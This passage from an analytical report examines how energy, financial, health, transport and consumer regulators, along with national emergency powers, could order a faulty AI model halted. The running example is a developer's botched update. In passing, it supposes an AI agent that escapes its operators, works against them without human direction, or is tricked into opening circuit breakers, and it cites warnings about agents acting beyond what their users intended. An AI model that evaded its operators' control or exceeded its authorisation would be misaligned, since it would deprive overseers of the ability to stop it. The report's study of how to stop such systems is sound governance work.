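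Cloud companies also have some power over open-weight models, because the largest models need expensive hardware that many users rent. A provider that offers an open-weight model as a ready-made service knows what it is running and can stop it. It knows much less about models that customers install themselves on bare rented machines, and nothing about copies that companies run on their own servers. To stop the copies on rented machines, the provider would have to inspect what its customers run or stop renting to them, and either would affect many people who were doing nothing wrong.

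How much this long tail matters depends on the reason for the halt. It hardly matters in the running example, because the faulty version is a hosted update that downloaded copies of other models don't contain. It matters a great deal if criminals are using AI to attack hospitals, since they can move to an open-weight model when they lose access to a hosted one. If an agent has escaped its operators but still sends each request to the developer, the developer can cut it off. If it can run on a copy of its model elsewhere, somebody has to find that copy first.

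Concentration makes a halt easier, but it also increases the damage. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models, while large ones can afford a wider range. A halt that took only a few phone calls could therefore stop work at thousands of small businesses that have no second model and nobody free to do the work by hand.

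## What can energy and financial regulators order stopped?

If the companies that control a model will not stop it, someone with legal power has to make them. Electricity and financial regulators have long had reason to prepare for emergencies, since a grid fault can black out a region in seconds and a faulty trading program can lose millions of dollars a minute. Their powers are among the fastest in civilian government. But most of these powers cover electricity, trades or banks, and lawmakers wrote many of them long before AI agents did such work.

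| Power | Who must obey | Trigger | Speed | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operating instruction (NERC standard IRO-001-4) | Grid operators, power plants, local distributors | A threat to the grid's reliability | Minutes | What the equipment is doing |
| Energy Secretary's order (Federal Power Act, section 202(c)) | Owners and operators of plants and lines | War, shortage or "other causes" | No notice or hearing needed | Little; it directs the supply of electricity |
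| Grid security order (Federal Power Act, section 215A) | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure | An attack or solar storm, declared by the President | No notice or hearing needed after the declaration | Equipment, and probably a utility's use of an agent |
| Securities emergency order (Securities Exchange Act, section 12(k)) | Exchanges, brokers and others in the market | A major market disturbance, or the threat of one | Same day | Trading, and possibly a broker's use of a model |
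| Temporary cease-and-desist order (Federal Deposit Insurance Act, section 8) | The bank named in the order | Likely serious harm to the bank or its depositors | On delivery | The bank's use of an agent |
| EU suspension (Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 42) | Financial firms | An unresolved risk at a designated supplier | Probably months | Those firms' use of a cloud or AI service |
| UK direction (Financial Services and Markets Act, section 312N) | Designated suppliers | A regulator's judgement that it is needed | Possibly at once | A supplier's service to UK financial firms |

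### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes the technical standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, these standards become binding under section 215 of the Federal Power Act once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A utility that breaks one can be fined more than $1 million a day. FERC can order NERC to write a standard but can't write one itself, and this process takes time even when the concern is urgent. Attackers shot at a large substation in California in April 2013. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a physical security standard, and it approved the standard that November.

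A new standard would therefore come far too late to stop a faulty model, but existing standards may prevent some problems. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. For the more important of these systems, the utility must authorise software changes, so a developer that updated an agent in a large control room without telling the utility could put the utility in breach. The agent in the running example only sends out maintenance crews, so it would probably fall outside these standards, even though its mistakes could kill someone.

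NERC can warn utilities much faster than it can write a standard. It emails alerts to them and usually finishes sending within an hour, according to NERC's *Who else will get this alert?*. NERC's *About Alerts* says that utilities need not respond to an advisory but must respond to a recommendation. The third and highest level, an "essential action", also requires a response, and NERC's board must approve it before it goes out, according to ReliabilityFirst's *NERC Alert*. Even an essential action only requires a utility to report what it has done. Unlike a standard, it does not oblige the utility to take the action.

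NERC issued one of these rare top-level alerts in 2026, about data centres that suddenly disconnect from the grid. Utilities had until 11 May to acknowledge it and until 3 August to respond, Utility Dive reported. The alert treated data centres as large customers and did not cover AI in control rooms. In the running example, an alert could still help, because NERC could use it to tell other utilities to check their own agents before anyone had the power to require it.

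Reliability coordinators issue the orders that utilities must follow in real time. Each coordinator monitors a large region of the grid day and night. PJM, for example, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The standard that NERC (2015) submitted for approval makes coordinators responsible for acting or directing others to act. Companies that run transmission lines, balance supply with demand, operate power plants or distribute electricity locally must carry out a coordinator's operating instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break a safety, equipment or legal requirement. When a coordinator gives an instruction by phone, the company's operator repeats it back and the coordinator confirms it. The whole exchange can take less than a minute.

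An operating instruction concerns the state of grid equipment, such as whether a line is live or how much power a plant produces. If an AI agent pushed a plant's output dangerously high, the coordinator could order the plant's staff to lower it without knowing that an agent was involved, which helps when the cause is still unknown. But the agent might raise the output again a minute later unless the staff also disconnected it, and the coordinator has no clear power to make them do so. The coordinator also couldn't recall a maintenance crew, because the electricity company decides where to send its crews.

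The Secretary of Energy can go further under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In wartime, or when the Secretary finds an emergency caused by a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment or by "other causes", the Secretary can issue orders without notice or a hearing. A malfunctioning AI that threatened the power supply could probably count as another cause. The difficulty is what the Secretary may order, which is temporary connections between facilities and the generation, delivery, exchange or transmission of electricity. Recent orders have kept old power plants available. One of them, Order No. 202-25-11, applied to TransAlta's coal plant at Centralia in Washington state, and six environmental and consumer groups challenged it in Sierra Club's *Motion to Intervene, Motion for Clarification, and Requests for Rehearing and Stay*. Such an order can keep the lights on while engineers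 deal with a faulty agent, but it doesn't tell anyone to switch the agent off. (Using it to cut a data centre's supply raises separate questions.)

### Does a malfunction count as a grid emergency?

Section 215A is more promising. Congress added it in 2015 to let the Secretary order emergency measures after the President declares a "grid security emergency". The declaration takes effect once the President gives the Secretary a written directive or determination identifying the emergency, according to the regulation as FindLaw reproduces it. The Secretary can then issue orders to NERC and to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after the President makes a new determination.

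*Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a 2018 study from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that the Secretary can issue orders to power companies under section 215A when attacks are "imminent" as well as when they are under way. Section 202(c) limits the Secretary to a list of electrical measures, but section 215A allows any emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. That should include telling a utility to disconnect an AI agent. A developer that only supplies the agent is probably not an owner, user or operator of the infrastructure, so the order would have to go to each utility.

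However, the running example, a developer's botched update, would probably not qualify as an emergency, however much of the grid it disrupted. The U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* defines an emergency as the occurrence or imminent danger of "a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse", a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by the sun), or a direct physical attack. The event must also have, or threaten, significant adverse effects on the reliability of the infrastructure.

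Section 215, the older provision on NERC's standards, defines a cybersecurity incident to include a "malicious act or suspicious event" (U.S. Code, *16 USC 824o*). A court could reasonably conclude from this that Congress knew how to cover unexplained events and chose not to when it gave the Secretary these much stronger powers.

The answer changes if an attacker is involved. A criminal who tricks a utility's agent into opening circuit breakers has committed a malicious act using electronic communication, even if the agent sends the commands. It is less clear whether the definition covers an agent that works against its operators without any human telling it to. The definition does not say that a person must commit the act, so a government lawyer could argue that the agent's own conduct is enough. The other side would reply that malice normally means a person's intent, and that Congress was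 plainly thinking of hackers and hostile states. I would not want an emergency plan to depend on how this dispute is resolved.

The cause might be unclear for the first few hours. A President who reasonably believed an attack was under way could probably make the declaration, and utilities would comply before raising any objections. The legal basis would weaken once engineers traced the trouble to a faulty update, possibly while some of the agents were still running.

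### Trading

Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading even when there has been no attack. It can suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It can suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but only after it notifies the President and he replies that he does not disapprove.

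The same section lets the SEC issue broader emergency orders when a major disturbance disrupts or threatens to disrupt the securities markets. Sudden price swings or a failure in the systems that process trades can qualify, whatever the cause. The SEC can then suspend its own requirements or impose new restrictions on anything it regulates. On 18 September 2008, during the financial crisis, it banned the short selling of shares in 799 financial companies, effective immediately. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) These orders normally last up to ten business days, and the SEC can extend them to a total of 30 calendar days.

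The SEC could make a good case for ordering every broker to stop trading with a particular AI model, because it already regulates how brokers control their automated orders. It would have a weaker case for ordering the developer to withdraw the model from everyone, including hospitals. Enforcing the order to brokers would also be awkward, because an exchange knows which broker sent a trade order but usually not which model suggested it. The SEC might have to rely on brokers to search their own systems, much as the Pentagon relied on its contractors to find Claude.

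Some market halts need no order from an official. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, though neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. The exchanges used these circuit-breakers four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Because the halts respond to prices, they work well for faults that nobody understands yet. But a faulty model keeps running through the pause and can send more orders when trading resumes.

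A fault can also ruin one firm without moving the whole market far enough to set off a circuit-breaker. SEC Rule 15c3-5 therefore requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself. The rule applies whether a person or an AI agent writes the order.

The best-known failure under this rule closely resembles the running example, although it didn't involve a language model. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital began using new software for customers' orders. A technician had copied it to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The function didn't track which orders it had already filled, so it kept sending them to the market. In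 about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC later found that Knight had struggled to stop its own system. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them that way. Once trading began, engineers suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Returning to an earlier version would rescue the hospital and the bank in the running example, but at Knight it made things worse because it activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the rule.

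An emergency order could not easily have helped, because the SEC would have needed to notice the odd trades, trace them to Knight and agree on an order while Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. A cut-off at the broker or the exchange is much better suited to such a fault. Several US exchanges introduced kill switches after the incident. European rules go further by requiring firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. This also partly solves the problem of queued instructions.

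Regulators have begun to apply the same thinking to AI agents. In a December 2025 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, warned that agents might act without human approval or beyond what their user intended. It suggested that firms consider where people should oversee an agent and how to track and limit its actions. It did not set a deadline for brokers to switch off an agent or give itself the power to order a shutdown.

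### Banks and the companies that serve them

In the running example, the bank's agent releases payments, so banking supervisors would be responsible for stopping it. In the United States these include the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, they can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Unless the bank consents, an ordinary order requires notice and a hearing, which would take weeks at least.

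A temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The supervisor must first find that the practice is likely to cause insolvency or a significant loss of assets or earnings, weaken the bank, or harm its depositors. The bank has ten days to ask a court to set the order aside, but must obey it in the meantime. An AI agent that releases suspicious payments all evening could justify such an order, and the supervisor could tell the bank to disconnect it without naming the model or understanding the fault. If 300 banks used the same agent, however, supervisors would have to serve 300 orders or persuade most of the banks to act voluntarily. I suspect most would disconnect the agent after a call from their supervisor.

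US supervisors also have some power over the suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act lets them regulate and examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The Act mentions bookkeeping, accounting and similar functions, and an agent that processes payments would probably be covered. The Act less clearly covers the developer of a general-purpose model, particularly if the bank rents the model from a cloud provider and has no contract with the developer.

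Bank supervisors have used formal orders against suppliers before. In April 2011, several agencies took action against Lender Processing Services, which handled foreclosure documents for banks. The company consented to the order, which followed an investigation into past conduct, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly supervisors could stop a supplier that objected.

### Europe's power over cloud suppliers

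The European Union has a more explicit system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA lets three European financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. The authorities used registers of financial firms' technology contracts to see which suppliers the sector depended on (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

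One of the authorities acts as "lead overseer" for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and require reports on what the supplier has done about recommendations, according to Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022). If a supplier fails to cooperate with these demands, the overseer must wait at least 30 days from notification before imposing a penalty, according to Advisera's *Article 35*. The penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A supplier that provides all the required information can still reject a recommendation without incurring this penalty.

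Authorities have to act through a service's customers to stop it. Under Advisera's *Article 42*, national supervisors can, "as a measure of last resort", require financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, partly or completely, until the supplier has dealt with the risks. This power covers AI models that a bank rents from a designated cloud company, because they are services of that company. But the supplier first has 60 days to say whether it will follow the overseer's recommendations, and supervisors then have to warn the financial firms. Because the procedure could take months, it is suited to forcing a reluctant supplier to repair a known weakness and would be no use on the first evening of the example.

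A national supervisor may be able to act faster, because DORA also allows it to order a financial firm to stop a practice that breaks the Act's rules. Those rules require firms to test and approve changes to their systems, so a bank whose payment agent changed overnight without its approval might well be in breach. The order would apply only to that bank, not to other users of the model.

Regulators' control over US cloud providers could also be limited, even though the Dora third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). Even a cooperative subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg may need engineers at its American parent to withdraw a model.

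None of the 19 is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, though he gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026). Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to join the list "sooner rather than later". The same article mentions a Google Cloud outage in October that affected several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage in November that lasted a day. These accidents suggest why supervisors would hesitate to order a sudden suspension.

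For now, European authorities are acting through banks and other financial firms. Their statement of 31 July 2026 on the technology risks of frontier AI asks these firms to strengthen prevention, detection and the management of cyber risk. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026), the statement places no new legal duties on AI suppliers but reinforces the contract terms that firms must already demand from them, including termination rights and arrangements for handling incidents. These terms could help a bank leave a supplier in an orderly way, but they give no official the power to order a model stopped.

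### Britain's more direct power

British regulators appear to have the strongest power over a supplier. The Treasury decides which companies count as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee them jointly. The first four, from 13 July 2026, were units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

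Most of this oversight is routine. Suppliers submit a self-assessment and attend a review meeting every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, and they must keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. But the Financial Services and Markets Act also lets a regulator direct a designated supplier to do or not do something, and appears to allow directions that take effect immediately. A regulator could plausibly tell a cloud provider to stop offering a faulty model to British banks, without first contacting each bank. After a serious breach of the rules, regulators can bar the supplier from serving financial firms.

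How regulators would use these powers against an AI model is still guesswork. The regime is only months old and exists to keep services running, so a regulator would have to argue that stopping one service protects the rest. Oversight also covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to UK finance, and the Treasury has not designated a specialist AI developer. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that after the July designations the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

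If the bank in the running example were British and rented its model from one of the four cloud companies, a direction might therefore stop its agent that evening, along with the agents of other British banks using the same service. The hospital's agent would keep ordering drugs, even if the same cloud company ran it in the same building.

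## What can health, transport and product-safety agencies order stopped?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including AI that reads scans or calculates insulin doses. It probably has no power to stop the hospital's agent in the running example, because the agent orders stock, and US law does not treat software for managing a hospital's inventory as a medical device. Even where the FDA has power, a manufacturer can slow it down by resisting.

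### How a medical device comes off the market

The FDA's definition of a recall includes some repairs. For example, a manufacturer that corrects an insulin pump's software is recalling the pump, even if patients keep it. If an AI model were a medical device and had a dangerous fault, restoring an earlier version would therefore usually count as a recall too.

Manufacturers carry out almost all medical device recalls voluntarily. They began 3,934 in the five fiscal years to September 2024, and the FDA ordered none of them, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). In 96% of cases the manufacturer had found the problem itself. The FDA has used its power to order a recall only four times since Congress granted it in 1990, most recently in 1992. The products were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

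In a voluntary recall, the manufacturer decides whom to notify and what they should do with the device. The FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains that the manufacturer can start before the FDA has reviewed the plan. If the recall reduces a health risk, the manufacturer must report it within 10 working days. The FDA then rates the danger. In 2024, it rated the most serious recalls, class I, an average of 32 working days after they started. The manufacturer checks that customers have acted, and the FDA eventually closes the case.

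The class I recalls in GAO's data that the FDA had closed lasted an average of 632 working days, or about two and a half years. This suggests how long officials can take to confirm that a stop has worked. It is a poor measure of how fast a recall protects patients, because hospitals may have stopped using the devices in the first week. FDA officials told GAO that they often skip in-person checks because they have too few staff.

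Persuasion can work within days or take most of a year. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about a breathing tube that could block patients' airways, and the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice two days later. In November of that year, the FDA asked another manufacturer to withdraw diagnostic devices the agency had never approved, and the recall began the following August.

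If persuasion fails, the FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device immediately and to tell hospitals and health professionals to stop using it, under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the procedure in *21 CFR Part 810*. The FDA must first give the company an opportunity to consult and find that the device would more likely than not cause death or serious harm to health. The company can ask for a hearing, which normally takes place within 10 working days of the order. The FDA then has another 15 working days to decide whether to turn the order into a compulsory recall, so the recall could come five weeks after the order.

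The procedure is dated. FDA staff serve the order in person or by registered or certified mail, and the company must notify its customers by "verified written communication, e.g., telegram, mailgram, or fax". The manufacturer of a hosted AI device could switch it off for every hospital before any of them received the notice. The FDA might have to argue that running a model for hospitals counts as distributing it. The order binds the company it names, while hospitals "should" follow the instructions they receive.

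The FDA will not order a medical device recalled from hospitals if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it, unless the hospitals can immediately replace it with an equivalent. This rule would suit AI well, because an official who wanted to withdraw a widely used model would have to make the same comparison.

### Which medical AI counts as a device

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. If so, the list contains nothing like the model that the four organisations share. Hospitals can still use such models for work that falls outside device law.

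Whether software is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from the definition. The FDA's *Step 2* explains that one exclusion covers software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples include billing, appointment schedules and inventory management. The hospital's ordering agent fits that description closely, but a government lawyer could argue that an agent that also chooses drugs or doses for particular patients is doing clinical work.

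Some clinical software is also excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Broadly, it must also work from ordinary clinical information, offer options rather than commands and let a clinician evaluate its reasoning, according to National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026). The FDA loosened its approach in January 2026 and now generally takes no action against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if that is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's view of software that drafts clinical notes is still unclear, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

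Software that falls outside the definition of a device is exempt from the FDA's rules for both new devices and those already on the market, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The same model could therefore be part of a device when it looks for strokes on brain scans but not when it orders drugs in the same hospital, and an FDA order would stop only the first use.

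Recalls of authorised AI devices have been uncommon. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which used a different database and method, counted 182 recalls across 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of those recalls began within a year of clearance, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended.

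These figures probably miss some faults. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. Ren and colleagues found a recall rate of 2% for stand-alone software and 12% for products that combine software with hardware. Hardware has more ways to fail, but makers of stand-alone software may also find it easier to fix a fault without calling the fix a recall.

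### Grounding aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act much faster. If its head finds that an air-safety emergency requires immediate action, the FAA can issue an order that takes effect at once. Unlike the Energy Secretary's power to protect the grid, this power does not require an attack or a solar storm.

The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Two days later, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said there was no basis for grounding the aircraft. He grounded it the next day, as The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) recounts. That was three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. Dozens of countries had already acted, including Canada and the members of the European Union, according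 to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

Once the FAA decided to ground the planes, the legal step was quick. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cites new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data, which showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA only had to show that a possible common cause needed investigation, not prove that there was one. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again, and airlines could get permits to move empty aircraft for storage or repair. An airline that ignored the order risked losing its operating certificate.

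Investigators later found that flight-control software had pushed each aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Every 737 MAX had that software, so this was a common-mode failure. The US grounding lasted until November 2020. The FAA said the aircraft could not return immediately even then, because it still had to approve each airline's revised pilot training and parked aircraft needed maintenance.

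A more recent case, closer to the running example, began on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost height. Airbus traced the problem to flight-control software that intense solar radiation could corrupt. Finding the cause and deciding to act took 29 days. On 28 November European regulators ordered airlines to fix the software on affected aircraft before flying passengers on them again, and the FAA issued a matching order. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected. Most needed only the earlier software version reinstalled, which took a few hours, and airlines had dealt with nearly all the aircraft by 1 December.

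The FAA could probably use the same power to tell airlines to stop using a faulty AI model to plan flights or maintenance. It knows every airline it regulates and can see whether a grounded aircraft is flying, but it would find it harder to tell whether an airline's planners had stopped using the model. It would also have no aviation-safety reason to stop the parcel carrier from using the model to assign lorries.

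### Recalling cars and suspending robotaxis

Cars have no equivalent of an FAA grounding order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a manufacturer to repair a dangerous defect, but it must first investigate, reach an initial decision and hear the manufacturer's response. The manufacturer can then challenge the order in court. As with medical devices, most recalls are voluntary, and the agency's influence comes from its power to act if the company refuses.

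Software updates have made the repair itself much faster. In January 2022 NHTSA met Tesla twice about a feature that let some cars roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla agreed on 20 January to recall nearly 54,000 cars and soon began disabling only that feature over the internet.

Software updates do not shorten disputes over whether a system is dangerous. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, again by software update. In April 2024, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

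States can act faster against robotaxis, which need permission to operate. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, effective immediately. The department said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

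Cruise's driverless cars had to leave California's public roads at once. The company could still test cars there with a safety driver, and its driverless cars in other states kept running until it paused them two days later. The state had taken 22 days to act, but the suspension was simple because one company controlled the whole fleet and needed the state's permits. The hospital and the bank needed no comparable permit for their agents.

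In a later case, the authorities did not suspend the service. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo robotaxis illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded more violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. In December it filed a voluntary recall of about 3,000 vehicles, which it carried out by software update, and its service continued throughout.

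California has since gone further with AB 1777, a 2024 law. From July 2026, it lets emergency officials tell a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The power is narrow, meant for fires and similar emergencies, but it gives civilian officials something like a commander's authority over AI systems and requires companies to prepare for such orders in advance.

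### Products that no sector regulator covers

The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers most goods that people use at home, at school or for recreation, apart from those with their own regulator, such as cars and medical devices. It can order a company to stop selling a dangerous product and to recall it, but normally only after a hearing. For an "imminently hazardous" product, it can ask a federal court to act sooner. Its public warnings may be faster still. In April 2021, after a child's death, it told parents to stop using a Peloton treadmill. Peloton at first called the warning misleading, but agreed to a recall 18 days later.

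These powers would cover an AI toy or household robot. It is less clear whether they would cover software without a physical product, and the agents in the running example are not consumer products.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and it can ask a federal judge for a temporary order while the case continues. It has no general authority over banks, many non-profit organisations or common carriers, so the bank is exempt and the hospital and the parcel carrier may be too. But the FTC could sue the developer. If the developer had promised that its agents would always wait for approval, the update might have made that promise deceptive.

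A judge who accepted this argument could order the developer to restore the old version for everyone. A judge can grant an urgent request within a day or so, but the FTC would first have to gather evidence and prepare the case, which is usually slow. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, to settle FTC charges about a system it had used between 2012 and 2020.

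The European Commission has more direct power over developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. The Commission would probably ask for information and evaluate the model first, so this power seems better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an urgent fault.

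### The running example, regulator by regulator

If the developer in the example failed to act, US officials would have to find a suitable legal power for each organisation. For the hospital, they would have to look beyond the FDA to the state health department, which licenses it, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance programme for older people. For the electricity company, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) may be more useful than an energy regulator, because the immediate danger is to the crew. For the carrier, officials could turn to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which supervises its lorries.

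| Organisation | Regulator | Power | Trigger | Addressee | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | State health department | Restrict or suspend the hospital's licence | Immediate danger to patients, under state law | The hospital | Perhaps a day, depending on the state |
| Hospital | CMS | End Medicare payments | Immediate jeopardy to patients | The hospital | About three weeks |
| Hospital, if the agent counted as a device | FDA | Order to stop distribution and use | Death or serious harm more likely than not | The software firm | Days at least, because the FDA must first offer to consult |
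| Bank | Federal banking supervisor | Temporary cease-and-desist order | Likely serious harm to the bank or its depositors | The bank | Perhaps a day to prepare; binding on delivery |
| Electricity company | Reliability coordinator | Operating instruction | Threat to the grid | The company | Minutes, but only for grid equipment |
| Electricity company | OSHA | Ask the company to remove the danger, then seek a court order | Imminent danger of death or serious injury to workers | The company | Hours if it agrees, days if not |
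| Parcel carrier | FMCSA | Order to stop some or all lorry operations | A safety violation that poses an imminent hazard | The carrier | Days, after an inspection or investigation |

The times are estimates, counted from when the regulator knows what is wrong. None of the orders would go to the developer, because these regulators supervise organisations or products within their own fields. Using a general-purpose model in a medical device, a bank or a lorry does not automatically bring the model itself under that field's regulator.

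The triggers leave further gaps. The FMCSA could act if the carrier's agent kept drivers on the road beyond their legal hours, but not if it sent parcels to the wrong cities. Similarly, an agent that does office work such as payroll, purchasing or handling customer complaints can cause serious losses at thousands of companies without creating the kind of danger that lets a safety regulator act immediately.

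Shared suppliers, such as the software firm that sold the hospital its agent, are also hard to reach with an order. State health departments license hospitals but usually have no power over the hospitals' software suppliers, so fifty departments might each have to contact hospitals about the same product. The FDA could deal with the firm directly, but only if the agent were a medical device.

No general US law appears to require these regulators to act together when they face the same faulty model. They can call one another, and some have agreements to share information, but each would receive reports about its own industry, in its own terms. The FDA reviews two to four million reports of medical device problems a year, according to GAO. A report about unchecked drug orders might not be among them, since the agent isn't a device, and it would give the FDA no reason to ask a banking supervisor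 about strange payments that evening.

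## Do national emergency powers reach AI in every sector?

Some emergency powers cover the whole economy, so a president or prime minister who could use one against AI would not need separate powers for hospitals, banks, electricity companies and parcel carriers. In the United States, however, declaring a national emergency does not by itself stop any activity. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the president to name the statutes he intends to use, and each has its own conditions. Congress wrote most of these statutes with wars, shortages and foreign enemies in mind.

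American officials who wanted to halt a model would probably consider five legal routes. Of these, only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and section 706 of the Communications Act depend on a presidential declaration.

| Legal route | Trigger | Who must obey | Use on software or networks | Main obstacle to a domestic halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A national security or foreign policy reason | Anyone exporting controlled US technology | Encryption software; a 2025 rule on model weights, dropped before companies had to comply | Americans using a model at home export nothing |
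| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | People and companies under US jurisdiction, in dealings with a foreign interest | TikTok, WeChat, Kaspersky | A domestic fault is not a foreign threat |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need, including the protection of critical infrastructure | US companies | Compulsory reports on the training of large models | The Act is for obtaining goods and sharing out scarce ones |
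| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war for wired networks; any proclaimed emergency for radio | Operators of communications facilities | Radio in the Second World War; never the internet | It covers communications, not models |
| Court injunction | A probable breach of law and irreparable harm | The defendant and those acting with it | The Coreflood malware, 2011 | A faulty update may break no law |

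### Five American powers

Export controls are probably the quickest tool. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and immediately require a licence for a particular product, as it did in August 2022 for Nvidia's most advanced AI chips going to China. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the government also used an export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026, pressing the company to disable two models worldwide.

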